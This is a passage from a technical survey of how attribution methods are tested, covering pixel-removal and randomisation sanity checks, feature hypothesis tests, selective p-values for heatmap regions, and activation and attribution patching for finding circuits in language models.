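This is limited evidence against the instability that Picard and colleagues found with many more methods and rules. Ra-NEM was also trained with all three rules, so no column measures its performance on a new one. A further test measured how much of the image had to be set to zero to change the predicted class. On ResNet50, this was 17 percent for Ra-NEM and 31 percent for integrated gradients, but Ra-NEM's training had again included replacement with zeros.

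Møller and colleagues argue that if people accept these curves as a measure of faithfulness, optimising them directly is the principled approach. Ra-NEM's results show that a network can learn to do well on removal tests, but they would look the same if the tests measured something other than faithfulness. For an input with ten features, one could try all 3.6 million rankings and keep the one that scores best, but the best-scoring ranking would still depend on the removal rule.

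A matched test is more informative when a method fails it. If integrated gradients with a black baseline does no better than random scores on a test that blackens pixels, a difference in reference can't explain the result. The likely causes are strong interactions between pixels, numerical error or a software fault, and an experimenter can investigate each of them.

Sometimes the user needs the attribution and the test to replace features with the same value. For example, if broken sensors report zero, an engineer who wants to know which failures would change the network's output most should use zero in both, even if the resulting inputs are off-distribution.

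## Tests against randomised models, labels and inputs

Randomisation tests check whether a real attribution score is unusual compared with its null distribution, the scores obtained after the experimenter breaks the relation being tested.

### From null scores to a p-value

In the loan example, retraining the network on $K$ different shuffles of the default records gives $K$ null scores $s_1, \dots, s_K$ for recently opened accounts. The p-value compares them with the real score $s$:

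$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{k : s_k \ge s\}}{1 + K}$$

If 3 of 99 networks trained on permuted labels give a score at least as large as that of the network trained on the real labels, the p-value is $(1+3)/(1+99) = 0.04$.

The formula adds 1 to both counts to include the real network as one of the runs. If there were nothing to learn, the real score would be equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it would have a 4 percent chance of being in the top four. Adding 1 also keeps $p$ above zero. With 99 null networks, $p$ can't fall below 0.01, however large the real score is.

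Networks trained on shuffled labels can still have large attribution scores. They have to memorise individual borrowers, which may make their outputs steeper than those of the real network. A real relation might then not stand out, so it can help to compare each feature's share of the total absolute score instead of its raw score.

Testing many features at once produces false alarms. If an image has 1,000 irrelevant pixels and each is tested at the 0.05 level, about 50 will be marked as relevant by chance. If the image also has 20 relevant pixels and all of them are marked, about 50 of the 70 marked pixels will be irrelevant.

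The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides 0.05 by the number of tests. With 1,000 pixels, a pixel is marked only if its p-value is at most 0.00005, which requires at least 19,999 null networks. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of marked features that are irrelevant. It finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest of the $N$ p-values is at most $k\alpha/N$, and marks the $k$ features with the smallest p-values. With 1,000 pixels, a target $\alpha$ of 0.2 and 99 null networks, it marks either no pixels or at least 50.

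### What each null destroys

| What the experimenter randomises | What stays the same | Question |
|---|---|---|
| The network's weights | Architecture and input | Do the scores depend on what the network learned? |
| The training labels | Features, architecture and training procedure | Do the scores depend on the relation between features and labels? |
| The value of one feature | Network and other features | Is the output unusual compared with what other plausible values would give? |
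| The attribution itself | Network and input | Does the attribution do better than random scores on some other test, such as deletion? |

An attribution method can pass one of these tests and fail another. An edge detector doesn't use the network, so its map stays the same when the weights or labels are randomised, and it fails both of those tests. It can still score higher than random maps on a test that favours outlines.

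The gradient can pass the label test and fail the feature test. Suppose a linear model has learned $f = x_1$ from data in which the label equals $x_1$. Its gradient is 1, while models fitted to shuffled labels have gradients near 0, so it passes the label test. But if $x_1$ has its average value in the input being explained, other plausible values give outputs both above and below the real one. The real output is therefore not unusual, and the gradient fails the feature test even though the model uses only $x_1$.

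### The original randomisation tests

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues introduced weight and label randomisation as tests of heatmaps. They measured how similar each heatmap was to the one produced after randomisation, but did not compute p-values. A method fails the test if randomisation barely changes its heatmap.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" uses two versions of the weight test. The main version replaces a network's weights with random numbers one layer at a time, from the output back to the input. The other randomises a single layer and leaves the rest unchanged. The paper uses Inception v3, an image network trained on ImageNet, which it randomises in 17 blocks, and smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

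"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" measured the similarity between two maps using the rank correlation of their signed scores, the rank correlation of their absolute scores, the correlation between their edge directions, and the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares small patches of two images.

The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed when the weights were randomised. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at each ReLU, barely changed even when every layer was random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map, also barely changed. For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the result depended on the similarity measure. The signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random, but the other measures stayed higher and the outline of a bird remained visible.

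For the label test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on permuted labels until the networks classified more than 95 percent of the training examples correctly. These networks did no better than guessing on new images. Their gradient and SmoothGrad maps differed substantially from those of networks trained on the true labels. The integrated gradients maps differed mainly in sign, and the digit was still easy to see.

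Attribution maps from untrained networks can show the outlines of objects because of the network's architecture. Adebayo and colleagues show this for a one-layer network that applies the same 3-by-3 filter across the image and sums the ReLU outputs. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby ReLU units are active. This pattern is constant within a uniform area, so the gradient is too, but at an edge the pattern changes and the gradient changes with it, even if the filter is random.

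### When a similar map is the right answer

The split result for integrated gradients comes partly from black pixels. With a black baseline, these pixels score 0 for every network. Suppose a digit covers 20 percent of an otherwise black image, and two networks have unrelated slopes. The absolute scores have a rank correlation of about 0.98, because the same 80 percent of pixels tie at zero in both maps. The signed scores have a correlation of about 0. Mukund Sundararajan and Ankur Taly objected in 2018 that integrated gradients passes the weight test when one keeps the signs. Their objection is convincing because the sign is part of the method's output.

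A second objection is that the task itself can make the maps from a random and a trained network similar, even if the method describes both networks faithfully. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a handwritten digit is the only thing in its image. A random network may respond to the digit because there is nothing else to respond to, and a trained network should respond to it too.

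They treat the task as a confounder, a common cause that distorts a comparison. The task determines both the trained network and the images used to test it. Their revised measure therefore averages over several tasks $t$ in which the image $x$ could occur:

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \bigl[S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\bigr]\,P(t \mid x)$$

Here $S$ is the heatmap, $M_t$ is a network trained on task $t$, and $M'$ is a random network.

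They then designed tasks for which a trained network should respond to different parts of the image than a random one:

- In one, the network has to tell whether the bottom half of a digit is missing.
- In another, images contain a digit and sometimes a rectangle or circle. One network learned to name the digit and another to name the added shape, both with 99 percent accuracy.
- In the third, two small photographs appear together, and only one determines the label. The network reached about 77 percent accuracy.

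In these tasks, guided backpropagation's maps differed clearly between trained and random networks. On the paired photographs, for example, the trained network's map marked only the relevant photograph, while the random network's map marked both. This refutes the claim that guided backpropagation never depends on the model. But Yona and Greenfeld tested only two methods and relied mostly on example maps. Their revised test is also easy to pass, and they acknowledge that it may not separate good methods from bad ones.

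### Noise that passes and layers that survive

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) start from a conflict between two kinds of test. Guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation do badly on weight randomisation, but they beat the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients when the researchers replaced up to 30 high-scoring regions of a photograph with blurred copies. The comparison covered three image networks and 1,000 photographs. Several of the researchers had developed layer-wise relevance propagation, and they acknowledge that the blurring test has its own off-distribution problem, but their explanation for the conflict doesn't depend on the blurring test.

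One cause is the similarity measure. For patches $A$ and $B$ from two heatmaps, SSIM is the product of two factors. One compares the patches' average scores and is at most 1. The other compares their patterns:

$$\frac{c + 2\,\mathrm{cov}(A, B)}{c + \mathrm{var}(A) + \mathrm{var}(B)}$$

Here $\mathrm{cov}$ is the covariance, $\mathrm{var}$ the variance and $c$ a small constant. A program that outputs fresh random noise for every network has a covariance of about zero, so its SSIM is close to zero, which counts as an excellent result on this test. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, so they can do well for the same reason. The test therefore can't distinguish a method that is sensitive to the weights from one that is noisy.

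The other cause is that randomisation starts at the output, which leaves the layers near the input intact for most of the test. If those layers don't respond to a patch of grass, no later layer can respond to it either, so a faithful method gives the grass a score of 0 both before and after the later layers are randomised.

Strong activations also tend to stay influential when they pass through random weights. Suppose two equally large groups of hidden units feed into a unit with random weights, and the activations in one group are at least five times as large as those in the other. By a theorem of Binder and colleagues, if the strong group's contribution is positive, the weak group's contribution matches or exceeds it at most about 6 percent of the time. Regions that activate the intact layers strongly are therefore likely to keep high scores.

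Some networks also have skip connections, which carry a signal past a layer unchanged. When the researchers randomised one late layer of ResNet-34, the class scores before and after were still strongly correlated. The network can be approximated as

$$f(x) \approx A(x; \theta) + B(x),$$

where only $A$ depends on the random weights $\theta$. A method that satisfies linearity has to keep the scores for $B$, so a map that changed completely would misdescribe the network.

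Binder and colleagues accept that an explanation should change when the network's behaviour does. They conclude that weight randomisation can show whether the scores respond to the weights, but that a larger change in the scores doesn't make one method better than another.

### Revised tests, and a method built to pass

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposes two modifications of the model parameter randomisation test (MPRT). Smooth MPRT averages over samples to reduce the effect of noise in the heatmaps. Instead of comparing heatmaps for similarity, Efficient MPRT randomises the whole network and measures how much more complex the heatmap becomes. An earlier workshop version, *Sanity Checks Revisited* (2023), reports that both variants gave more reliable results than the original test.

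Efficient MPRT randomises every layer, which avoids the problem of intact lower layers. But it assumes that the correct map is more complex for a random network than for a trained one. The single-layer network that traces edges gives some reason to doubt this, since a random network's gradient can also have a simple outline.

A method can also be designed to pass these tests. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (Gupta and Arora, 2019) presents a method that computes gradient times input for every class and compares the scores at each pixel. A pixel keeps its positive score for the predicted class only if no other class gives it a higher one, and its negative score only if no other class gives it a lower one. All other pixels get 0.

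A pixel that scores 0.4 for the predicted class and 0.6 for another therefore ends up with 0. This makes some sense, because the pixel raised the other class's output more. But it also raised the predicted class's output, and the remaining scores no longer have to add up to that output.

Random weights make the map almost blank. With 1,000 classes and independent random slopes, the predicted class has the highest score for about one pixel in 1,000 and the lowest for another one in 1,000, so about 0.2 percent of pixels keep a score. Gupta and Arora give half that figure because they count only the highest scores. In their experiments on VGG-19, an image network, the map was nearly blank after randomisation. This shows that the competition works as intended, but any rule that erases most of a random network's scores would also pass this test.

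The original test is still in use. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies both randomisation tests to networks that locate objects in an image. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomises a new kind of image network layer by layer, much as in 2018, and reports large changes in its heatmaps. The critics don't object to this yes-or-no use of the test, but it is still disputed what, if anything, the amount of change measures.

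### Testing features against plausible replacements

The weight and label tests change the network. Burns, Thomason and Tansey (2020), in *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing*, leave it alone and randomise the input instead. Their Interpretability Randomization Test works as follows:

1. Choose the features, or groups of features, to test.
2. Replace one of them with a plausible value drawn given the others, as a conditional reference does.
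3. Run the network and record its output.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 $K$ times and compute the p-value with the formula above, using outputs in place of attribution scores.
5. Do the same for the other features and apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure.

This can take thousands of runs per image. A faster version, the One-Shot Feature Test, draws one replacement per feature and records the difference $z_i$ between the real output and the new one. If a feature is unimportant, $z_i$ is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of large negative differences therefore estimates how many large positive ones are due to chance. The test marks every feature with $z_i \ge z^*$, where $z^*$ is the smallest threshold for which

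$$\frac{1 + \#\{i : z_i \le -z^*\}}{\#\{i : z_i \ge z^*\}} \le \alpha$$

If 20 features are above the threshold and 3 are below its negative, the ratio is (1 + 3)/20, which just meets a target of 0.2. With that target, the test marks either no features or at least five.

Burns and colleagues measured the error rates on artificial data where they knew which features were important. Each feature had a 30 percent chance of coming from an unusual distribution centred on 4. One model had 100 features in 50 pairs and added a fixed amount to its output for each pair in which both features were at least 3 in absolute value. The other was a neural network trained to add up the absolute values of 25 features. The table shows the false discovery rate, then the power (the share of important features found), for one-sided tests with a target false discovery rate of 0.2.

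| Features | Model | 100 draws per feature | One draw per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Thresholds | 0.002 / 0.393 | 0.006 / 0.836 |
| Independent | Neural network | 0.139 / 0.979 | 0.212 / 0.962 |
| Correlated | Thresholds | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.073 / 0.025 |
| Correlated | Neural network | 0.129 / 0.716 | 0.142 / 0.611 |

Only one false discovery rate exceeds the target, and only slightly. Power varies far more than the false discovery rate. Both tests found almost nothing in the threshold model with correlated features, probably because the replacement values were often as extreme as the real ones.

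The benchmark counts a feature as important only if its value came from the unusual distribution, but the neural network uses all 25 features. For example, a feature with an ordinary value of 1.5 still adds 1.5 to the output, even though the benchmark doesn't count it as important.

The guarantees also assume that the replacements come from a suitable distribution. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure needs tests that are independent or positively related in a certain way, and the one-draw test needs independent differences. For a collection of independent images with up to $N$ tested regions each, the proven limit on the false discovery rate rises to $N\alpha$.

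That weakens the results on photographs. Burns and colleagues tested 222 hand-picked regions in 50 images with Inception v3 and marked 72 as important at a target error rate of 0.2. At least one image must have had five or more regions, so the proven limit on the error rate is at least 100 percent, which rules out nothing. The actual rate could be much lower, but nobody knows which regions were truly important.

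The replacement model matters in practice too. In one photograph of an airship, the test marked a patch of empty sky. The program that filled in the patch had produced an unrealistic image, and the probability of "airship" fell from 0.970 to 0.811. Replacing the airship itself lowered the probability to 0.052. When the researchers took regions chosen by an object detector and shifted them diagonally by one pixel, the sets of marked regions overlapped by about 75 percent on average.

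### Testing a region that the heatmap chose

If a researcher uses the heatmap to choose which region to test, an ordinary p-value is too small. For example, in an image of 100 pixels of pure noise, testing the most extreme pixel at the 0.05 level gives a "significant" result 99.4 percent of the time.

Selective inference corrects for this by comparing the result only with other cases that would have led to the same choice. Suppose a heatmap marks every pixel that is more than 2 standard deviations brighter than expected, and one marked pixel is 2.1 standard deviations brighter. An ordinary one-sided test gives $p = 0.018$. But 79 percent of noise pixels that exceed 2 also exceed 2.1, so the selective p-value is 0.79. The pixel would have to be about 3 standard deviations brighter than expected to reach a selective p-value of 0.05.

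Miwa, Duy and Takeuchi (2023), in *Valid P-Value for Deep Learning-Driven Salient Region*, extend this to regions chosen by a neural network. They compare a patient's brain scan with a scan from a healthy person. A heatmap method called CAM marks a region in the patient's scan, and the test asks whether the average brightness there differs between the scans:

$$p_{\text{selective}} = P\bigl(|T| \ge |T_{\text{obs}}| \,\big|\, \text{the heatmap marks the same region}\bigr)$$

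Here $T$ is the difference in average brightness and $T_{\text{obs}}$ is its observed value.

To find which scans produce the same region, the method varies $T$ while holding the rest of the data fixed, so the scans change along a straight line. The network must be piecewise linear so that the program can calculate exactly where along this line the marked region changes. The p-value then comes from a normal distribution restricted to the stretches where the region stays the same.

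In simulations with 1,000 pairs of pure-noise images at each of four sizes, from 64 to 4,096 pixels, the selective test and the Bonferroni correction both controlled false positives at the 0.05 level, but the ordinary test did not. The Bonferroni correction had the lowest power because it corrects for every region the heatmap could have marked, and an image of 256 pixels has $2^{256}$ possible regions. The selective test had the highest power at all four signal strengths tested.

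On one real scan without a tumour, the ordinary p-value was 0.00 and the selective p-value was 0.78. On a scan with a tumour, the ordinary p-value was also 0.00 and the selective p-value was 0.0002.

These p-values rely on the noise being independent and normally distributed with the same variance at every pixel, and on that variance being known or estimated from separate data. If the true standard deviation were 1.5 times the assumed one, a 5 percent test would give false positives about 19 percent of the time, even without any selection. The noise in real scans may also be correlated between neighbouring pixels.

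The test compares the scans and doesn't examine how the network reached its prediction. A small p-value is evidence that the marked region looks different from the same region in the healthy scan. The p-value would be just as small if the network had relied on another region that the heatmap missed.

### What passing leaves open

A method can pass the weight and label tests and still give the wrong scores. Suppose a program computes integrated gradients for a photograph and then swaps the left and right halves of the heatmap. The heatmap still changes when the weights or labels change, but its scores are on the wrong pixels.

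The tests also can't show which method is better when two methods divide the same output differently. For $w x_1^2x_2$ at (1, 1) with a zero baseline, integrated gradients gives scores of $2w/3$ and $w/3$, while Shapley values are $w/2$ each. Replacing $w$ with a random value changes both sets of scores by the same factor.

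## Tests by intervention inside language models

Experimenters can check attribution scores more directly for hidden units than for input features. Removing the word "Barcelona" from a prompt means putting something in its place, and a blank or a random word may produce an off-distribution input. A hidden unit already takes different values on different prompts, so an experimenter can record its activation on a second prompt, insert that value into the run on the first, and measure how the output changes. If the unit's attribution score is meant to predict this change, a mismatch would show that the score is wrong.

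### Replacing one activation

Researchers call this procedure activation patching. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, pair a prompt that names the city Barcelona and leaves its country blank with the same prompt about Beijing. Let $a$ be a unit's activation on the Barcelona prompt and $a'$ its activation on the Beijing prompt. The effect of the patch is

$$\Delta = F(a') - F(a),$$

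where $F$ measures the output of the Barcelona run. A common choice for $F$ is the logit difference, which here is the model's raw score for "Spain" minus its raw score for "China". The model recomputes everything that depends on the unit and leaves the rest alone. If the logit difference falls from 5 to 2, the effect is −3. Only one thing has changed, so the experimenter needs no rule for dividing the credit.

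Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) point out in *MIB* that such a patch gives the unit a value it would take on a real prompt. The combination of values may still be unusual, because a value from the Beijing prompt now appears alongside values from the Barcelona prompt.

Testing each unit by intervention takes a separate run of the model. Kramár and colleagues calculate that a prompt of 1,024 word pieces has 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters.

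### Estimating the effect from a gradient

Attribution patching, a method named by Neel Nanda, estimates all these effects at once. It multiplies the change in each activation by the output's slope:

$$\hat\Delta = (a' - a)\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial a}$$

The slope comes from the unpatched run, so two forward runs and one backward pass are enough to estimate the effect of patching each unit. Apart from the sign, the estimate is gradient times input with the other prompt's activation as the baseline.

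The estimate fails where the output is flat. Suppose $F(a) = 1/(1+e^{-a})$, which is how an attention weight responds when only one of its input scores changes. Let $a = 6$ and $a' = -2$. The output falls from 0.998 to 0.119, so the measured effect is −0.878. But the slope at 6 is only 0.0025, and multiplying it by the change of −8 gives an estimate of −0.020, which is more than 40 times too small.

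Integrated gradients averages the slope between the two activations. At the five evenly spaced points 5.2, 3.6, 2.0, 0.4 and −1.2, the slopes are 0.005, 0.026, 0.105, 0.240 and 0.178. Their average is 0.111, which gives an estimate of −0.887. When only one unit changes, completeness guarantees that the estimate approaches the measured effect as the number of points grows.

Kramár and colleagues describe another failure, in which a unit's direct effect on the output nearly cancels its effect through later layers. Suppose the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, for a total of 0.10. If the gradient estimate of the indirect effect is 10% too large in magnitude, the estimated total is $1.00 - 0.99 = 0.01$, a tenth of the true value.

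They correct both problems. For the vectors that determine attention weights, they compute the new weights exactly and use the gradient only for the rest of the model. This would give the exact answer in the example above. To address cancellation, they repeat the backward pass once per layer with that layer's gradient set to zero, and average the absolute estimates. One of these passes removes the indirect effect, so it no longer cancels the direct effect.

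One study tested attribution patching, with and without corrections, on Pythia language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. It counted the runs each method needed to find and confirm the units with the largest effects. Attribution patching beat every alternative tested, including patching random groups of units, and the corrections usually improved it further. The study assessed how well the estimates rank the units but did not report how close the estimated effects were to the measured ones.

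### How large the errors are

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured those sizes in models with up to 9 billion parameters. They also tested a correction that adds the curvature of the output:

$$\hat\Delta + \tfrac12 (a'-a)^2\,\frac{\partial^2 F}{\partial a^2}$$

In the example with the flat slope, this changes the estimate only from −0.020 to −0.098. Splitting the move from 6 to −2 into five steps and correcting each one gives −0.920, much closer to the true value of −0.878.

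The table shows the average error for the five components with the largest measured effects, as a percentage of the range of measured effects. In the names task, the model reads that Mary and John went to a store and that John gave someone an apple, and must supply "Mary". In the facts task, it completes a factual statement.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One curvature step | Five curvature steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
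|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | too slow to run |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 | too slow to run |

The errors of about 40 percent for Gemma-2-2B are puzzling, because integrated gradients for one component must converge to the measured effect, yet two numerical schemes left almost the same error. Either both schemes need far more steps, or the estimates and the measurements didn't change exactly the same thing. The table is good evidence that plain attribution patching can be badly wrong, but the size of the error that remains with integrated gradients is less certain.

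An error can also make attribution patching rank an important component too low. One attention head (a part of a layer with its own attention weights) in GPT-2 had the seventh-largest measured effect, but attribution patching ranked it 27th. The curvature correction moved it to 12th.

Zhang and Wang propose a warning score, which is the size of the curvature term divided by the size of the original estimate. In the example, the score is about 4. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89 percent of the components whose error exceeded half the true effect. However, it flagged 40 percent of all components, and only 36 percent of those had such a large error.

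Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, extend the comparison to models with up to 32 billion parameters. They measure 256 neurons per layer exactly. Most are the neurons with the largest estimates, but some form a representative sample. The method adds the median error in this sample to every estimate it has not checked.

Compared with using the same computing time only on the largest estimates, this lowered the average error by 17 to 26 percent on Gemma-2-9B, 11 to 24 percent on Qwen3-14B, and 14 to 18 percent on Qwen3-32B. A correction learned from earlier prompts was less dependable. It cut the error in average effects by 75 to 79 percent for factual completions on two smaller models, but raised it by 52 percent on the names task for one of those models.

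Agreement between estimated and measured effects also varies between models that control robots. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.972 between the two for GR00T N1.7. For π0.5, attribution patching predicted that changing the direction in an instruction would have the largest positive effect of all the changes tested, but the measured effect was negative.

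### From single units to circuits

Researchers often use these scores to find a circuit, a small set of components and connections that accounts for a model's behaviour on one task. To score the connection from component $u$ to component $v$, edge attribution patching multiplies the change in $u$'s output by the gradient at $v$'s input:

$$(z_u' - z_u)^\top \nabla_v L(s)$$

Here $z_u$ and $z_u'$ are $u$'s outputs on the two prompts, and $L(s)$ is the chosen measure of the output on prompt $s$. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) replaces the single gradient with the average of gradients taken at blends of the two prompts, to avoid gradients of zero. A blend of "Barcelona" and "Beijing" is not a word, so these gradients come from inputs the model never saw in training.

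MIB compares such methods on four tasks: the names task, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. It tests a circuit $C$ by replacing everything outside it with activations from a paired prompt:

$$\text{circuit faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the logit difference, $N$ is the whole model, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component replaced. If the logit difference is 4 for the whole model, 0 for the empty circuit and 3 for the circuit being tested, circuit faithfulness is 0.75. Mueller and colleagues compute faithfulness for ten circuit sizes, from 0.1 percent of the connections to all of them, and average its distance from 1, so a lower result is better.

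| Method | GPT-2, names | Qwen-2.5, names | Gemma-2, names | Llama-3.1, names | Llama-3.1, hard science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Measured effect of each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | not run | not run | not run |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| The same with integrated gradients over blended inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
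| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.76 |

Integrated gradients did best on average, though slightly worse than the plain gradient on the hard science questions. Information flow routes, which scores connections by how similar one component's output is to another's input, did much worse. Like attention flow, it doesn't measure how a change affects the output.

The poor result for measured effects on Qwen-2.5 is surprising because the other methods only approximate those effects. Mueller and colleagues measured the effects on fewer examples because the measurements take so long. They also note that the effect of removing one connection may not predict the effect of removing many. A good circuit is therefore weak evidence that a method estimated each connection's effect correctly.

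The benchmark also includes a model trained to have a known circuit. It scores methods on this model by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen connection inside the circuit ranks above a randomly chosen one outside it. A random ranking would score about 0.5 and a perfect one 1. Edge attribution patching scored 0.73, and a version that applied integrated gradients to the activations scored 0.81. Ranking connections by their measured effects scored 0.28, which means that connections outside the circuit usually ranked above those inside it.

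*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that, in a competition based on MIB, combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects worked particularly well.

### Testing scores for learned directions

A single hidden unit often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to separate them by rewriting a layer's activations $h$ as a sum of learned directions $d_j$:

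$$h \approx \sum_j x_j d_j$$

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) approximates a language model's activations as a sum of directions, called features, each multiplied by a strength $x_j$. It is trained to keep most of these strengths at zero for any given text. Many features match a recognisable concept. To patch a feature, an experimenter changes its $x_j$ and recomputes the activations from the sum.

SAE features aren't always better than ordinary units for locating a concept. Mueller and colleagues looked for the part of Gemma-2 that stores the position of the correct answer to easy science questions. They swapped the values of selected ordinary units or SAE features between prompts. Averaged over layers, the answer changed as predicted 63 percent of the time with ordinary units and 54 percent with SAE features.

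Xie and Al-Moubayed scored features in GPT-2 Small from a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 32,768 features. To get cases with a known cause, they also built 100 minimal pairs, in which the two texts differ by one edit. They either deleted the only positive or negative word from a film review or added a short clause such as "it was awful" to a neutral sentence.

They then tested whether SHAP gave higher scores to SAE features whose activation had changed than to randomly chosen ones. To measure causal recovery, they set each candidate feature to zero in the edited sentence and correlated the features' shares of the edit's effect with their attribution scores. Local SHAP explains one sentence, and global SHAP averages the scores over 2,000 sentences.

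| | Word removed | Clause inserted |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, local SHAP | 0.520 | 0.792 |
| AUROC, global SHAP | 0.509 | 0.792 |
| AUROC, probe weights | 0.503 | 0.610 |
| Causal recovery, local SHAP | 0.254 | 0.536 |
| Causal recovery, global SHAP | 0.163 | 0.458 |
| Causal recovery, probe weights | −0.099 | 0.167 |

After a deletion, a changed feature outranked a random one only 52 percent of the time, close to chance. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. The procedure may also contribute to the weak causal recovery, because if deleting "wonderful" switches a feature off, setting that feature to zero in the edited sentence has no effect, however much it mattered in the original.

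The better result for insertions also has two weaknesses. Global SHAP ranks features the same way for every sentence, yet its AUROC matched that of local SHAP, so AUROC may mostly have reflected how well a method identifies features that matter in general. Local SHAP did better only on causal recovery. An inserted clause also changes more than the sentiment, because it adds several words at the end of the text, where the researchers read the activations.

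SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input gave exactly the same global results, but these count as one piece of evidence because the probe was linear and all three methods therefore compute the same score. The slope for feature $j$ is its weight $w_j$ everywhere, so the score is $w_j(x_j - b_j)$, where $b_j$ is the feature's average in the reference data.

The test's readout, GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful", was also imperfect, because it moved in the expected direction for only 77 percent of the deletions and 70 percent of the insertions. When it moved the wrong way, a correct attribution could have looked wrong.

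A separate test on 100 ordinary reviews measured how well local and global SHAP ranked features by the size of their effect. Among features active in a given review, the average correlations were 0.20 for local SHAP and 0.29 for global SHAP. With inactive features included, they were 0.41 and −0.27, because many inactive features had high global scores but removing them did nothing. Local SHAP predicted the direction of the effects better.

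### Which activation to put in its place

Intervention still requires a reference, because the experimenter has to choose the replacement value. Suppose a unit's activation $a$ is 3 on the current prompt, 2 on average and 5 on another prompt, and the output is $2a$. Replacing 3 with zero changes the output by −6, replacing it with the average by −2, and replacing it with the other prompt's value by +4. All three measurements are correct, but they differ in both size and sign.

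The choice of the second prompt also matters. If it swaps Mary and John, patching identifies the units that distinguish the two names. Mueller and colleagues note that replacing a name with a random one changes the task to preferring the right name over a random one.

The benchmark also includes results for edge attribution patching on GPT-2 with three kinds of replacement values. Circuits scored 0.03 with values from the paired prompt, 0.29 with averages and 0.30 with values trained to disturb the model as little as possible, where lower is better. The benchmark's final test uses paired prompts, so the method that used the same replacement values had an advantage, as it would in a pixel-removal test.

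An experimenter can also patch activations from either prompt's run into the other. Suppose that the output is $\max(a, b)$, where $a$ and $b$ are the activations of two attention heads, and that both are 1 on the first prompt and 0 on the second. Replacing one head's value with 0 in the first run leaves the output at 1, so neither head is necessary. Inserting one head's value of 1 into the second run raises the output from 0 to 1, so either head is sufficient.

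Replacing both heads in the first run lowers the output to 0, although the effects of replacing them one at a time sum to 0. Scores for single units can't show this joint effect, even if they match every single-unit measurement. Testing pairs quickly comes to require a lot of compute, since 1,000 heads form about 500,000 pairs. Zhang, Zheng and Wang likewise warn that accurate scores for single components don't establish that a circuit is faithful.

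Later units can also compensate for a patch. If a head adds 1.0 to the output directly and a later head makes up 0.7 when the first is removed, the measured effect is only 0.3. An experimenter can recover the direct effect of 1.0 by holding the later head fixed. But as Kramár and colleagues point out, measuring only direct effects misses every unit that acts only through other units.

### The case for integrated gradients between layers

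For theoretical reasons, some researchers prefer to use integrated gradients to measure how strongly each unit in one layer influences each unit in a later one. They vary the earlier layer's activations directly, whereas conductance varies the input along a straight line.

The argument starts from the axioms that are supposed to rule out all but path methods, so it has the same gap that Lundstrom and colleagues found in that claim. It then adds a requirement about the coordinates used to describe a layer's activation vector. If the axes are rotated so that one points from the baseline to the activation vector, that axis should receive all the credit, because the activations don't differ from the baseline along any other axis.

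Suppose the baseline is (0, 0) and the activations are (1, 1). Rotating the axes by 45 degrees changes the activations to $(\sqrt2, 0)$. The straight path never moves along the second new axis, so that axis scores 0 for every network. A path through (1, 0) moves along it and can give it a nonzero score. Shapley values average over such paths, so they can also violate this requirement.

*NeurFlow* (Cao, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) offers some empirical support from image networks. It reports a strong correlation between a unit's integrated gradients score and how much removing that unit changes what a unit in the next layer responds to.

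One critic objects that the slope near a baseline of zero or the average gives little information about what a network does at its actual activations. The critic also sees no need for completeness and doubts that any sensible attribution has it. A defender replies that without completeness the scores can be any size, so they hardly count as shares of anything.

Integrated gradients can be faster than patching when there are many pairs of units to score. For a single pair, however, a patch takes one run, while integrated gradients takes a backward pass at every step.

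The choice of baseline is also unresolved. An average baseline may not carry over from one layer to the next. If a unit is −1 half the time and 1 half the time, its average is 0, which a ReLU leaves at 0, but its average after the ReLU is 1/2. Scores computed layer by layer would then use inconsistent baselines and no longer add up.

Positive and negative scores can cancel when combined over many prompts. Taking the square root of the summed squares avoids this, but the combined scores no longer satisfy completeness.
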